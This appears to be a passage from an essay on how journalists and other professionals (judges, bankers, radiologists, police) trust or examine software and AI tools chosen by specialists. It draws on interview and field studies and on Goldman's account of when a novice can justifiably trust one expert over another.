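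Journalists can also come to trust guidelines without examining them. A reporter who follows P8's document assumes that its writers looked into the tools. If they considered only the tools' outputs, following the document carefully could make her overconfident in the transcription service.

More recent interviews, with 16 media professionals in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, fit the distinction between checking outputs and examining tools. *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* found that journalists checked what AI tools gave them, which does not necessarily reveal what the tools had left out. The researchers illustrated the problem by asking three AI systems an open question whose answer was in a publicly accessible German investigation. Two failed to find the relevant figures and the third gave incorrect ones. When the researchers supplied the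 web address, all three answered correctly. A journalist who had never heard of the investigation could not have supplied it. (The researchers picked this case to show how an omission can happen, so it doesn't indicate how often it does.)

The interviewees generally treated such limitations as problems of craft that they could solve with better prompts or more checking. When a draft got lost in technical details, P07, who has an editorial and management role at a German public broadcaster, concluded, "That's obviously a prompt error." P07 may have been right, but a journalist who always blames the prompt will rarely ask whether the newsroom chose the wrong tool.

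Not every "not my job" in these interviews seems to be evasion. P04, an editor at a German commercial news organisation, called recommendation "not my business" because the publisher decides on distribution. P13, a Chinese journalist, said that platforms such as Douyin decide who sees the organisation's videos. Both seem to be describing accurately who has control. Participants at broadcasters with their own distribution services had ideas about what recommenders should do, and one wanted at least one in five recommendations to come from outside the user's echo chamber. The sample is small, but it suggests that people take more interest in decisions they can influence. The editor at de Volkskrant may have had very little say over the advertising department's trackers.

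All of this evidence depends heavily on what people told an interviewer. Editors may describe careful testing that they did only once, or claim to know less than they do out of modesty. The silo study quotes an RTL editor who offered to name a technology if the interviewer would say whether it counted as AI. The researchers take this as a sign that editors leave such questions to more technical colleagues, but the editor could equally have been unsure of the definition. Observation avoids some of these problems. Researchers who watched the developers at Ekstra Bladet for months never saw a journalist come to ask about the work, although that was only one tabloid.

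Researchers would learn more by asking a journalist and a specialist separately who had checked a vendor's terms, and then comparing their answers with the purchasing records. If each names the other, the check probably never took place. None of these studies did this, though Xiao and colleagues came closest by interviewing both groups and then bringing some of them together.

### Who answers when something goes wrong

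Journalists may leave a system to specialists and still get the blame for what it produces. In *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, P08, a journalist at a German public broadcaster, describes a case in which the journalist responsible for an AI-generated image in a news report "had to leave her position". P08 felt sorry for her, since she had obviously been busy and stressed, but still held her responsible because "we own our stories". Six of the 16 participants, including P08, held a human author or editor responsible for errors involving AI, mostly in response to hypothetical cases.

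P07 placed the responsibility with management, reasoning that no organisation could employ 15,000 people to double-check AI text. But P07 made an exception for employees who used AI negligently or ignored approval procedures, which could cover many people. P07 uses a personal AI assistant at work because the approved tools don't meet all of the newsroom's needs. P12, a journalist at a Chinese state-affiliated organisation, recalled a manager suggesting that anyone short of ideas should ask AI for a dozen questions. P12 also said that pay and resources limited how much verification was possible. An employee in either position could easily be outside the official procedure when something goes wrong, and management could then hold that employee responsible.

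Involving journalists in decisions about tools would not necessarily solve this. Sorrentino and colleagues distinguish involvement that supports editorial agency from involvement that shifts responsibility onto staff who are already stretched. For example, a reporter might sit through one vendor's demonstration and later hear her managers say that the newsroom had approved the tool.

Mistakes in published work are also easier to trace to a person. The image appeared in a report that somebody made, but no byline shows who decided to buy an image generator or chose a setting that lets a vendor train on interviews. An editor who starts investigating a mistake from the published item will reach the journalist first and may stop there. If the hospital employee's recording leaks, there may be no faulty article to start from. The reporter could truthfully say that her transcript was accurate, the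 engineer that the accounts were secure, and the lawyer that the contract was valid.

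## How other professions respond to tools they cannot evaluate

Judges, bankers, radiologists and police officers are also responsible for work they do with software that other people chose. If they defer to specialists as some journalists do, the cause is probably general, such as the difficulty of judging complex software, but if they don't, they may have something that journalists lack. Researchers have observed people in all four occupations for months or years. These observations are better evidence of behaviour than most of the newsroom interviews, although each study covers only a few workplaces.

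### Courts and newsrooms that ignored their software

Angèle Christin, a communication scholar at Stanford, compared how journalists and criminal justice professionals respond to algorithms. According to the Stanford News article *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017), she observed three newsrooms in Paris and two in New York between 2011 and 2015, then began gathering information on four criminal courts, three in the US and one in France. She interviewed reporters, editors, judges, defence lawyers and probation officers.

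Managers in the newsrooms put audience-measurement programs such as Chartbeat on every employee's computer and encouraged writers to follow the traffic on their stories. In some of the newsrooms, writers didn't use the programs, and a few avoided them on principle. One writer found looking at the figures "kind of stressful".

Many judges and prosecutors ignored the scores from risk-assessment tools, which use a defendant's criminal history, social background and other variables to estimate the chance of reoffending or missing a hearing. Many people in criminal justice doubted the tools' reliability because for-profit companies make some of them. A former prosecutor preferred "to look at actual behaviors" and called the data behind the scores controversial.

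These workers could see the software's figure or score but often not its code, which tends to be proprietary and hard to follow. They could also do their jobs without the software. A judge still had the case file, and a reporter could write a story without knowing how many people had read the last one. So they could easily ignore the software without examining it first.

Managers at these organisations liked to emphasise how data-driven they were, but Christin found a gap between this picture and what people did. The gap matters for oversight because an executive who counts software licences will believe that the tool informs decisions even if staff ignore it. Ignoring a tool is also a crude protection against its errors. Supporters of risk scores hoped that courts would use them to release low-risk defendants from overcrowded jails. A judge who ignores every score avoids the biased ones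 but also loses any sound ones that would have justified a release.

The newsroom half of this fieldwork is more than ten years old, and journalists can no longer avoid metrics so easily. A writer who never opens Chartbeat may still work for a newspaper whose recommender ranks articles by predicted clicks.

### Four groups in one investment bank

Bankers in the same bank can differ in whether they examine their tools. For *When Knowledge Work and Analytical Technologies Collide*, Anthony (2021) spent two years observing how four groups in an investment bank used analytical technologies, which structure and process data. Anthony was interested in situations where experts, who are usually expected to understand their tools deeply, instead "black box" a tool, trusting it without understanding how it works. The four groups validated their financial analyses in two distinct ways.

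All four groups worked for one bank, so the employer and the industry alone can't explain the difference. This is a reason to be careful about generalizing about how "bankers" or "journalists" respond to software, since two desks at one newspaper could easily differ as much.

In *Three Essays on the Relationship Between Technological Tools and Knowledge Work* (2018), a dissertation, Anthony looks for explanations in how colleagues interact. Anthony notes that newer tools contain assumptions that workers used to make themselves, much as a recommender contains assumptions about what makes a story important. The bankers also had no theory or physical test to settle whether an output was right. An engineer can load a beam until it bends, but there is no equivalent test for a company valuation or a front page. People in that position have to decide among themselves what counts as a good enough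 check.

The dissertation also found that people leaving one group prompted changes in how the rest used a technology. This seems plausible for newsrooms too. If the IT colleague who "knows about numbers" resigned, the editors who had relied on him would have to learn something about the system or find someone else to trust. (Another of the essays argues that status affects whether workers try to understand their tools' assumptions. It is a theoretical model, so it doesn't show how large that effect is.)

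### Radiologists in three departments

Radiologists are a harder test, because a missed cancer can kill a patient. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied 40 radiologists at a large US teaching hospital. Over ten months from January 2019, they watched the radiologists work for more than 500 hours, took notes on over 1,000 cases and held 33 interviews, most of them informal. The radiologists used separate AI tools for lung cancer, breast cancer and bone age, a measure of how mature a child's skeleton is.

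All three tools used neural networks and had good published results, but none gave reasons for its answers. The radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the tool's answer. In each department, the two differed in most of the cases the researchers watched.

Radiologists in the lung department investigated these disagreements. When the tool marked an unexpected spot, they zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring slices of the CT scan, changed the contrast and looked at the patient's earlier scans. One radiologist, Dr. T, saw that the tool had marked three areas he hadn't flagged. He rejected one mark and accepted two. He never learned why the tool had marked them, but the scan held enough evidence for him to judge whether it was right. Lebovitz and colleagues call this work "AI interrogation practices".

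In the breast department, radiologists usually glanced at the tool's marks and dismissed them. "It's not worth my time to evaluate it," one of them said. Each radiologist saw more than 100 patients on a typical day and spent under three minutes on each, so one extra minute per patient would have added more than an hour and a half to the day.

The bone-age radiologists tried to understand the tool but had little to help them do so. They normally compared one X-ray of the child's hand with textbook images for ages a year apart. The tool gave answers such as 11 years and 8 months, and they couldn't see how anyone would get such a precise figure. When they disagreed with it, they looked at the same X-ray and the same textbook again, which rarely changed their minds.

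Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference: whether the tool reduced the radiologists' uncertainty, how much time they had, and how rich their other technology was. These reasons fit the cost-benefit model of checking fairly well. A CT scan gave the lung radiologists a good chance of finding out whether they or the tool was right, so checking was worth the extra minutes. A second look at the same hand X-ray gave the bone-age radiologists almost no chance of that. In the breast department, each check took too much time, and after years of false alarms the staff expected little from it.

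The study can't show which reason mattered most, because it covered only three departments and they differed in many ways. The lung radiologists checked even though they were overworked too, so time pressure alone doesn't explain the difference between departments. The bone-age tool was also much newer than the other two, and its users might have developed better methods later. Enthusiasm and seniority are unlikely explanations, because the researchers found similar attitudes to AI across the departments, and junior and senior radiologists used the tools in similar ways.

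Lebovitz and colleagues describe radiologists in the breast and bone-age departments as mostly accepting or ignoring AI results blindly, but in nearly all of the cases they recount, the radiologists ignored the results. This is good evidence that experts may disregard a tool they can't question, but weak evidence that they will accept its results without scrutiny. It also doesn't show that ignoring the tools was a mistake, since the hospital lacked full information on what later happened to patients.

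### A feature that the hospital left out

The bone-age radiologists once discussed how to tell what the algorithm had used in an individual case, but they didn't know of a way. Lebovitz and colleagues later learned from published material that the algorithm could produce maps showing which areas of an X-ray had mattered most to a result, but the hospital had not implemented this feature.

So these radiologists looked at every output, disagreed with many, and still didn't know about a tool decision that affected their ability to check. The reporter with the transcription service is in much the same position when she corrects every transcript without knowing about the training setting. The radiologists had far more education and status than most reporters, and it didn't help them here, because someone else had configured the tool and they had no reason to suspect that it could do more. (The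 maps might not have settled many arguments. Knowing that the tool looked at the wrist doesn't show that it was right to.)

In published tests, the bone-age tool matched radiologists' judgments of "normal" or "abnormal" in over 95% of cases, yet the hospital's radiologists often disagreed with it about the age. If the normal range for a boy is 7 to 11 years, a radiologist who says 8 and a tool that says 9 years and 10 months agree that he is normal, although they are nearly two years apart. Someone who knew only the published percentage would have found the radiologists' doubts hard to understand, because it measured agreement on a less precise question than the one they were asking. This is a problem for the view, held by a leader of AI research at the hospital, that explanations are unnecessary as long as users can see that a tool performs well.

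### How far the hospital evidence has aged

These observations date from 2019, and medical AI has improved a great deal since. Knowable Magazine reported in 2026 that AI now matches or exceeds radiologists' performance. A breast radiologist who dismisses a current tool as quickly as those colleagues did probably loses more, and the false alarms that justified the habit may be rarer.

AI tools have improved, but how doctors should work with them is still unsettled. Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar argued in a 2025 editorial that AI and radiologists should have clearly separate roles. Rajpurkar described the field as "stuck between distrust and dependence", according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025). This description fits the hospital study quite well, but it is an advocate's opinion, not a measurement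 of how often radiologists check.

Under one such arrangement, AI would handle certain kinds of cases alone and radiologists would concentrate on the rest. This would save the time the breast department spent on marks it ignored. Radiologists would also no longer check the AI's output in the cases it handled, so patients would depend more on whoever chose the tool and decided which cases to give it. Doctors would then be more like an editor whose newspaper personalises every reader's page.

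Rajpurkar also told Radiology Today in 2025 that evidence about cognitive biases comes from studies of relatively narrow tools, and that generalist models, which look for many conditions at once, might change how people and AI work together. He co-founded a company that makes such a model, so he has a stake in the answer, but he may be right that the older findings won't carry over. A model that reports on dozens of conditions could give a radiologist many more claims to check in the same three minutes, or it could be accurate enough that checking most of them is a waste of time. To find out, researchers would need to measure what the lung study did, including how long radiologists spend on a disagreement, what other evidence they open and how often they change their minds.

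### Police officers who replaced the predictions

The Dutch police gave some employees the job of explaining an algorithm to colleagues. Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva (2022), in *In the land of the blind, the one-eyed man is king*, followed them for 31 months, from October 2016 to April 2019. The police's own data scientists had built a system that predicted where and when crimes such as burglary were most likely. It coloured the riskiest squares on a map but did not show why they were risky. Back-office staff called intelligence officers explained the predictions to local police managers, who used them to decide where to send officers.

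At first, the intelligence officers just copied the predictions into a document, which took 168 drop-down selections for one weekly overview. They didn't know why the system had marked a particular square, but one of them assumed that the managers probably did. The managers didn't know either, and they found the lists too long to use. The data scientists, who worked in another building and met the officers about twice a year, thought the officers could explain the predictions without knowing how the model worked. Everyone believed that someone else knew why the system had marked a square, or that nobody needed to know.

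The intelligence officers then asked the data scientists what lay behind the predictions and got a list of variables, with no indication of which ones had mattered in a given case. So they went to the police reports, where they found what looks like a fault. If a family left home at 08:00 and returned at 18:00 to find a broken window, the report gave the whole period, but the system apparently used only the starting time. If a burglary is equally likely at any moment in those ten hours, only 40% of such burglaries happen between 08:00 and noon, but this method would place all of them in that period.

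Finding this problem required knowledge of burglary reports but not of machine learning. The officers suggested a different calculation, and the data scientists replied that theirs was the "only scientifically proven method". When an officer said the system was predicting car break-ins where cars were not allowed, a data scientist insisted that the place was a car park. The data scientists may have been right about the car park, but their replies gave the officers little reason to keep reporting problems.

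The staff who passed the system's predictions to managers gradually stopped relying on it. They cut the predictions they passed on from an average of 28 time slots to five, and from 56 locations to two, and added details about locks, housing and possible suspects. Later they asked their local IT desk for a simple Excel-based tool that showed past crime patterns, and based their advice on that and their own judgment. The managers never noticed the change. They got one slide with a short recommendation, looked at their phones during the explanation, and mostly did what the slide recommended.

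One manager's reasoning is a clear example of delegated trust. He expected the recommendation to be worth following because he thought people who knew about the system had considered it. They had, but he was wrong about how much the system had to do with the result.

Nobody compared the two methods, so the officers' advice may have been better or worse than the system's. Burglaries in the area fell by 47% in a year, and the managers gave the algorithm much of the credit, although the intelligence officers were already deleting most of its predictions. Burglaries might have fallen for unrelated reasons. Such predictions are also hard to check, because if no burglary happens, either the prediction was wrong or the patrol prevented one.

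### How opaque the police system really was

The data scientists said that the model's reasoning probably went beyond human reasoning. Waardenburg and colleagues also treat it as opaque in practice, even to its makers, because of the volume of data and predictions. But the system used logistic regression, one of the simpler techniques in machine learning. A logistic regression multiplies each variable by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

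total = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₇x₄₇

Here b₀ is a starting value, each x is one of the system's 47 predictive variables, and each b is its weight. The model then turns the total into a probability:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total))

In an invented example, the starting value is −4. Recent burglaries in a square add 1.8, house prices add 0.4 and everything else adds 0.2. The total is −1.6, which gives a probability of about 17%. Without the recent burglaries, the total would be −3.4 and the probability about 3%. Anyone with the weights and the data could see that recent burglaries were the main reason for the prediction.

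One intelligence officer had asked for this kind of information, and said that even the top three variables would help. Another explained that his advice would depend on the variables. He would suggest patrols if a prediction was based on past burglaries, but if it was based on the area's wealth, he would suggest warning residents to improve their locks.

The team could probably have produced such a list, unless it had transformed the variables in some unusual way. The list would have been much better than a coloured square, though it would have needed careful reading, because related variables can share weight and a variable can predict burglary without causing it.

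Users are poorly placed to judge the claim that a system is impossible to explain, because it is a technical claim. The intelligence officers stopped asking partly because the specialists told them there was no simple answer. A journalist who hears that nobody can say why the recommender chose a story should ask what kind of model it is. The statement may be accurate for a large neural network, but it is false for a formula with three weights.

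### Comparing status, time, feedback, liability and intermediaries

The table compares the courts, the hospital and the police with the reporter's transcription service. The entries on time and feedback in the courts are inferences from how courts work, not Christin's findings. The table leaves out the bank because the most useful contrast there is between groups with the same employer.

| | Judges and prosecutors | Radiologists | Police intelligence officers | Police managers | Reporter using the transcription service |
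| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status | High | High | Low at first | High | Authority over her story, not the software |
| Time | Often short | Short, especially for mammograms | Explaining predictions was their job | Wanted very brief advice | Short |
| Feedback on errors | One-sided, since a jailed defendant can't show that release was safe | Partial | Ambiguous | Crime figures with many causes | Good for the transcript, almost none for the settings |
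| Personal liability | Answer for their decisions | Answer for the diagnosis | Answer for their advice | Answer for where officers go | Answers for the story |
| Intermediary | Sometimes, such as a probation officer | None | They were the intermediaries | The intelligence officers | The IT department |
| Response | Many ignored the scores | Lung staff questioned, the others mostly ignored | Questioned, then quietly replaced | Accepted | Accepts |

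Workers' status is a poor predictor of whether they question a tool. The intelligence officers, whose work colleagues regarded as low-status, investigated their system more persistently than anyone else in the table, while their managers showed no interest. Status seems to matter more for what workers can do about their doubts. The officers' questions didn't change the model, and they hid their substitute from the managers, whereas a judge who doubts a risk score can usually disregard it.

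Liability seems to make professionals less willing to accept a tool's output, but not much more likely to scrutinize it. "At the end of the day, you're still responsible," said one of the lung radiologists, explaining why she couldn't simply trust the machine. Her colleagues in breast imaging were just as responsible for their diagnoses, but they mostly ignored their tool. Liability may also lead someone who fears blame for a missed cancer to give extra weight to a tool's warnings and none to its reassurance, whichever is more accurate. Another radiologist said that if something looked worrying, a normal result from the tool could not justify cancelling a biopsy.

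Having an intermediary is the factor most clearly associated with acceptance. The police managers had capable intelligence officers to interpret the system for them, and took this as a reason not to examine it themselves. This was efficient, and the officers probably found problems that the managers would have missed. But the managers' trust would have looked the same if the officers had been careless. Newsrooms that rely on bridging staff run the same risk.

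Feedback on errors was weak nearly everywhere, so it can't explain much of why some workers questioned their tools and others didn't. The workers who questioned them had independent evidence about the same case. The lung radiologists could compare the tool's answer with a detailed scan, and the intelligence officers could compare it with thousands of police reports. The police managers had no such evidence in front of them and accepted what they received. The breast radiologists show that evidence alone isn't enough, because they had images and patient histories but lacked time and no longer expected to learn anything from the comparison.

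Quiet avoidance seems most likely when people distrust a tool, can do the work without it, and have managers who don't check whether they use it. It is hard to measure, and probably common, because the people involved have little to gain by announcing it. A researcher discovered the intelligence officers' substitution by sitting beside them for much of the three years. In an hour-long interview, one of the managers would have told the researcher that the station used algorithmic predictions successfully.

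### Where journalism differs

Most of these studies are about individual outputs, such as a score, a mark on a scan or a coloured square. Lebovitz and colleagues distinguish understanding one result from evaluating a whole tool by its methods, training data and performance. Journalists who question AI output resemble the lung radiologists in some ways, since a reporter can check a transcript against a recording just as a doctor can check a mark against a scan. But journalists defer to specialists mainly on decisions about tools, and even the radiologists had little say in those decisions in practice.

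A judge can also set aside a risk score and rule on the case file, an option reporters don't have with a recommender. Courts may therefore look more independent than newsrooms partly because their tools were only advisory.

A disagreement is also easier to see in medicine. Regulatory guidelines required the radiologists to form their own view and compare it with the tool's before writing a report. A reporter normally reads the transcript without having made her own, and no editor ranks the whole front page by hand to see how the recommender's version differs. Newsrooms could do this occasionally, but nobody requires it. The requirement didn't guarantee scrutiny at the hospital, since all three departments followed it but only one regularly investigated the differences.

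Regulation also gave the radiologists a more stable tool. At the time of the study, an approved clinical AI system in the US could not keep learning while doctors used it, and its vendor needed further approval to update it. Regulators had at least examined the product before it reached the hospital. A transcription company can change its model or its terms on training data without regulatory approval, so even a careful check that a newspaper made last year may be out of date.

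## When trusting a specialist is reasonable

A newspaper employs a security engineer so that its reporters don't have to master security themselves. Hardwig's point that nobody can hold the evidence for everything they believe also applies to the engineer, who presumably relies on lawyers for questions of libel.

An amateur's check can be worse than none. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of transcription services have a serious fault in their terms. A reporter who reads the terms catches one in ten of the faulty services and wrongly flags one in five of the sound ones, perhaps because she misreads a clause that lets the company process audio, which it must do to transcribe anything. Out of 1,000 services, she would flag five of the 50 faulty ones and 190 of the 950 sound ones. Only 2.6% of the services she flagged would be faulty, compared with 5.6% of those she passed, so a newsroom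 that took her advice would do worse than one that chose at random. Her check helps only if she flags a larger share of the faulty services than of the sound ones, and she has no easy way to find out whether she does.

Journalists who improvise their own security may not be able to judge how safe it is. In *Security by Obscurity*, McGregor and Watkins quote one who was trying to use Dropbox less and had turned to a USB stick: "I actually have no idea how safe that is." *Individual versus Organizational Computer Security and Privacy Concerns in Journalism* (McGregor, Roesner and Caine, 2016) reports that technologists at news organisations also had concerns about USB drives.

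Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that expert judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgments, and that experts are vulnerable to much the same biases. This seems a good reason to doubt a data scientist's forecast that personalisation will raise subscriptions, but it is a poor reason to doubt her report of a setting she has just looked up.

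### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Even if deferring to specialists is sensible in general, a reporter still has to decide whether to trust a particular one. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can justifiably trust one expert over a rival without becoming an expert herself. He objects to Hardwig's description of such trust as blind, because a novice who lacks an expert's reasons for a claim may still have her own reasons to think that one expert's case is better than the other's. Goldman discusses five sources of such reasons: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by other experts, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

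Suppose two data scientists disagree about whether a new recommender will bury local news. Much of their evidence is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that someone outside the field can't tell whether it is true. The reporter can still watch how they argue. If one of them answers every objection and the other never does, that is some evidence about who knows more. But Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers may only reflect practice at debating. *How to think about journalism in a world of experts* (Time, 2025) reports a sharper objection, that conspiracy theorists are often very good at producing counterarguments. Reporters also seldom see such a debate. They usually hear about a recommender after someone has chosen it, or watch a vendor demonstrate a language model with nobody arguing the other side.

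Agreement among several specialists looks more promising, but its value depends on how they came to agree. Let H be the claim that a service is safe for confidential interviews. An engineer, X, vouches for it, and then so does a lawyer, Y. In Goldman's analysis, the reporter should multiply her odds on H by

P(X vouches | H) ÷ P(X vouches | not H) × P(Y vouches | X vouches and H) ÷ P(Y vouches | X vouches and not H)

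Suppose the reporter starts at even odds, or 50%, that a service is safe, and the engineer vouches for 90% of safe services and 30% of unsafe ones. His word triples her odds, which raises her confidence to 75%. If the lawyer examines the service separately and is just as reliable, her odds triple again and she reaches 90%. But if the lawyer repeats the engineer's opinion 80% of the time, whether or not it is true, the lawyer's ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.8, or one, and the reporter should stay at 75%. Ten more colleagues who did the same would add nothing. Goldman compares such people to the followers of a guru.

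Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but denies that a follower's agreement is always uninformative. In a newsroom, for example, if the lawyer repeats the engineer's view because she has often seen him turn out to be right, her agreement is some evidence that he is reliable. But the reporter would need to know that this was her reason, and such details rarely reach the newsroom. The same problem arises when the reporter hears that a dozen other publishers use the same language model, since they may all have copied one another.

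Degrees and accreditation are easier to find out about. Goldman treats them as another form of agreement, because the people who award them vouch for the holder's grasp of the field. But they are easy to misread. A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that a data scientist can build a recommender, but very weak evidence that he has examined how this one affects court reporting. The newspaper's engineer can't look inside a vendor's language model, so he may be an expert on it only in what Goldman calls the weak sense, meaning that he knows the existing evidence and what prominent researchers think of it.

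To illustrate the effect of interests, Goldman cites an analysis of published research on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Reporters can easily apply this test to a vendor, which wants to sell its product, but less easily to colleagues. A product manager whose bonus depends on clicks has a stake in a recommender that maximises them, but reporters don't normally know one another's targets, let alone the product team's. Someone with a stake in the answer may still be right, and as Time notes, people without one may know less about the subject. Goldman thinks a bias shared by a whole field is a bigger problem, because asking another member won't reveal it. If data scientists generally treat clicks as a fair measure of what readers value, a second data scientist will probably endorse the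 first one's recommender.

Goldman thinks a specialist's track record may be the best evidence of all. He argues that a novice can recognise success in a field she doesn't understand, because a claim she can't evaluate at one time can be obvious later. Very few people today could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will be able to see for themselves. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that other people don't.

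Journalists can check some claims about newsroom systems by using them. If an engineer says that a transcription service can cope with a noisy courtroom, the reporter will know by the evening whether he was right. But if he says that the vendor doesn't keep her recordings, she may never find out whether that's true, however long she uses the service. Claims about a recommender can be partly checked. The data team can show her whether its click forecasts came true, but she can't see other readers' pages, so she can't tell whether local news is reaching them. A language model's past performance may also become an outdated guide, because the vendor can change the model.

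*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* presents a more pessimistic argument, that novices can't count on such methods to get them from doubt to a better justified judgment. That may be right about scientific disputes, but it seems too gloomy for most decisions about tools. The reporter mainly needs to know whether anyone examined the service with confidential interviews in mind, and she can ask. Journalists already put similar questions to their sources, such as who is paying for the research and who disagrees with it. (They don't always think of the software in the same way. Time's paper is about how journalists should judge expert sources, and Time discloses using Otter to help transcribe the interviews for it.)

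### Technical competence and editorial authority

Goldman's five tests all assess whether someone is likely to know the truth in a particular domain. A decision about a newsroom system usually also involves a question outside the specialist's domain, and passing the tests gives the specialist no extra authority to answer it.

If an engineer has been right about every outage for ten years, his record is a good reason to believe him about the next one, because a competent engineer is much more likely to have such a record than an incompetent one. But if he also thinks that council stories deserve half of the homepage, his record is not evidence that he is right, because good engineers are no more likely than bad ones to hold the correct view on this, if there is one. In the formula above, the record then has a likelihood ratio of one, so hearing about it should not change how sure the reporter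 is that he is right.

Time makes the same point about the pandemic. Epidemiologists know far more than other people about slowing the spread of a virus, but they have no exclusive knowledge of how to weigh personal freedom against illness and death.

A single word often covers both questions. When an engineer calls a service "safe", he may mean that an outsider is very unlikely to get hold of a recording, which he is well placed to judge. He may also mean that this risk is acceptable, which depends partly on what the reporter promised the hospital employee. Calling a language model's summaries "accurate enough" is ambiguous in the same way. A data scientist can measure that 2% of the summaries contain a serious error, but whether a newspaper should publish summaries with that error rate is an editorial decision that a more precise measurement wouldn't settle.

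Specialists should still have a say, because facts affect what a value requires. An engineer who warns that a local-news quota will fill the page with school fairs is telling the editor something important about the quota. Specialists can also have sound editorial judgment, though it doesn't come from being good at data science. The data scientist at Ekstra Bladet may have shown such judgment when questioning the ban on recommending sex content.

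Editors have authority because they have to answer for what the newspaper publishes, not because they have special access to moral truth. An organisation can give a product manager the same kind of authority over the homepage by appointing her to decide and making her answer for the result. A reporter would then have a reason to go along with the manager's decision even if the reporter thought it mistaken. The reporter would not have that reason if an engineer ended up with the decision only because nobody else understood the settings page.

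### Computer security as an older test

News organisations had to decide how far to rely on security specialists well before they had language models, so researchers have studied this kind of trust for longer. For their 2016 paper, McGregor and colleagues interviewed 15 journalists, seven editors and seven technologists in the US and Europe between November 2014 and September 2015. The two groups named quite different concerns:

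| Concern | Journalists (of 15) | Editors and technologists (of 14) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protecting sources | 6 | 8 |
| Phishing (messages that trick people into giving away access) | 0 | 8 |
| Password sharing | 0 | 10 |
| Third-party or cloud services | 1 | 7 |

The comparison is slightly unfair, because the interviewers asked technologists and editors to name their organisation's most serious security problem but asked journalists largely about communicating with sources and managing data. Still, the fact that none of the journalists mentioned phishing is striking, because an attacker who gets into one email account may find other people's sources there.

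McGregor and colleagues suggest that journalists either didn't know about the risk or didn't consider it their responsibility. One technologist summed up some colleagues' attitude as "can't IT just fix it". That attitude would be reasonable if IT provided the protection these journalists were relying on, but only one organisation in the study supplied security software by default. An editor complained that the IT department was so reluctant to impose one solution on everyone that "they have no size that fits anyone". Only six of the 15 journalists had the rights to install security software themselves.

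McGregor and Watkins found that journalists and editors commonly believed security mattered only for work sensitive enough to interest a government. One journalist who covered education, crime and poverty, for example, thought security technology would be really useful on the national security beat. Interviewees held this view regardless of their security knowledge or investigative experience, and only a handful had a coherent picture of how digital communication works. The 22 interviewees seem to be the same people as in the other paper, minus the technologists, so the two papers don't confirm each other.

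This view is partly reasonable, because a government hunting for a leaker probably starts with the reporters who cover intelligence. But an attacker who only wants a way into the organisation can use anyone's account. Reporters who think they are of no interest to attackers will underestimate this risk. If they weigh the effort of asking against the benefit, as with other checks, they will see little reason to ask what the specialists are doing about it.

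How much journalists can do to protect themselves also depends on their jobs. *The Information Security Cultures of Journalism*, based on interviews with 16 staff and freelance journalists in Canada, found that investigative journalists worried about surveillance and legal threats from the state, while other journalists worried more about companies and individuals. Employment status influenced how able they felt to protect themselves. This makes sense because a freelancer may have no IT department to defer to and must either learn about security or trust a vendor directly.

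### Experts by accident

Jennifer Henrichsen's report for the Columbia Journalism Review describes how newsrooms handle security when nobody has the job of keeping journalists secure. Between February and December 2019, she interviewed 30 people, mainly journalists, security technologists and media lawyers in the US, whom she found through other interviewees. Most newsrooms had no dedicated security team and relied on "security champions", people who cared about the subject and taught their colleagues informally. One media lawyer's best examples of these champions included a science reporter and someone who did visual work.

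These champions often did a lot of good, but colleagues chose them by a weak version of Goldman's credentials test, going to whoever seemed most technical. One security technologist, who had been a data journalist at the New York Times, told Henrichsen that "IT and data journalists are not information security experts", although people in an average news organisation treat them as such. Being able to analyse a spreadsheet is little evidence that someone can protect a source. In 2017, OpenNews and BuzzFeed's Open Lab published a training guide partly for these "accidental experts", which suggests that they were common.

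Champions also lacked authority. The same media lawyer, who gave reporters some training, said, "I can't make anybody do anything." What champions built could disappear when they left, and some trainers were wary of creating a single security post because a news organisation could easily cut it. Responsibility then fell back on individual journalists, some of whom gave up on security altogether because the advice was so complicated and full of exceptions. Henrichsen calls this "security nihilism", and it looks a lot like resignation.

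A visible security tool was not good evidence of a secure newsroom either. Henrichsen argues in *Understanding Nascent Newsroom Security and Safety Cultures* (2022) that news organisations adopted SecureDrop, a system for anonymous tips, without necessarily changing their core practices, and that adopting it gave them legitimacy. A reporter could easily have taken the SecureDrop link on her newspaper's website as a sign that someone was protecting her other communications too.

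Delegation worked better where the organisation handled the difficult technical work itself. A security director at an investigative outlet said that PGP, a notoriously awkward email encryption tool, is "not that bad if somebody else sets it up on your computer". Journalists there also deferred to a specialist, but one whose job was to protect their sources.

### The Panama Papers

The Panama Papers, a leak of 11.5 million documents about the offshore dealings of a Panamanian law firm's clients, are the best example of journalists deferring successfully to specialists. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) ran the project for about a year before publication began in April 2016. Nearly 400 journalists around the world worked on the documents, and as far as anyone knows, they exposed neither the source nor the project.

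McGregor, Watkins and colleagues (2017), in *When the Weakest Link is Strong*, interviewed five people who had shaped the project's systems and analysed a survey of 118 participating journalists. A small central team gave the journalists three online systems, for searching the documents, talking to one another and charting connections. Every login required two-factor authentication, usually a code from a phone as well as a password. The team also required PGP. "It was not a choice," one editorial leader said, and anyone without a PGP key could not access the project's forum.

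These rules were demanding for the respondents. Almost half had never used PGP, and 45% had never used two-factor authentication. Yet 63% rated the rules as fairly easy to follow, and only 10% found them very hard. One respondent, who admitted to being "kind of technologically challenged", thought the security was probably as simple as it could be while still working.

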